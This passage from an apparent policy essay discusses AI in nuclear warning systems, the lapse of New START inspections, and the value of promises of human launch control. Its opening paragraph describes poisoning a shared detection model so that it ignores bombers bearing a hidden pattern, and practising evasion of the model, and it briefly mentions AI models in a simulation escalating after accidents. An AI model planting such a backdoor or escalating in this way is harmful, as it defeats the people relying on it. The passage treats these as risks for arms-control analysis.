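The third step is the weakest. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poisoned training data can plant a hidden flaw. For example, one side might teach the model to ignore any bomber with a certain pattern painted on its wing. The other side's secret test pictures wouldn't reveal this unless they included the pattern. Both sides could also use their copies of the model to practise hiding from it. Each would therefore also want a private model to compare results with, and the shared one would mainly give them a common starting point for discussing disagreements.

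### Inspections after New START

An alert from such software is most useful when someone can check it in person. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites can't do.

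When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had inspected the other's forces under the treaty for nearly six years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) instead says they ended in 2023, when Russia formally suspended its participation and halted the required data exchanges.

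No inspection arrangement for American or Russian deployed nuclear forces has replaced New START. Each side still has its own satellites and other sensors, and the 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches remains. But New START also banned both sides from interfering with each other's monitoring satellites, and that ban ended with the treaty. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, no longer helps either, because the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. China was never part of New START and has rejected American calls to join a successor.

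Arms control talks have made little progress. In February the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia and the United States both saw a need to start them as soon as possible, but he ruled out an informal extension of the old limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September he said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The dialogue that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in November still has no timetable. Inspections to verify a promise about launch software, which is much harder to inspect than a missile, are therefore unlikely soon.

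### Are unverifiable promises worth having?

Promises of human control are useful mainly for their effects at home. An American engineer whose superiors ask for an automatic launch mode can point to section 1638, and a member of Congress can demand an explanation. Neither has to wait for Russia or China to verify anything. A promise can also outlast the government that made it. The Trump administration's statement of May 2026 kept the main commitment of the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy, to have a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions.

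Promises may also build an international norm. If a government broke its promise and a defector revealed it, the government would have to answer for breaking its word as well as face foreign criticism. This is a mild form of tying hands. It would hardly restrain a leader who expected to lose a war, but it might influence officials years earlier, when they decide what to build and which options to leave out.

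Critics reply that the promises draw attention to the moment of launch, while AI enters the work that comes before it. Williams lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as examples. Sheَّ thinks it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments. Kimball thinks the principle is necessary but insufficient without definitions and accountability.

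False assurance could also lead a rival to misread a signal. If Beijing believes that humans control everything in the American system, it will interpret an alert that began with a software error as deliberate, just as the models in Payne's simulation interpreted accidental escalation.

The critics are right that the narrower promises give false assurance. Biden and Xi's statement, for example, would permit almost any use of AI short of the final decision. But this is a reason to widen the promises, since withdrawing them would remove the domestic constraint without reducing the use of AI in warning and intelligence. A government could reduce this false assurance by publishing, alongside its promise, a list of the nuclear warning and planning tasks for which it already uses AI and the point at which a person checks each one.
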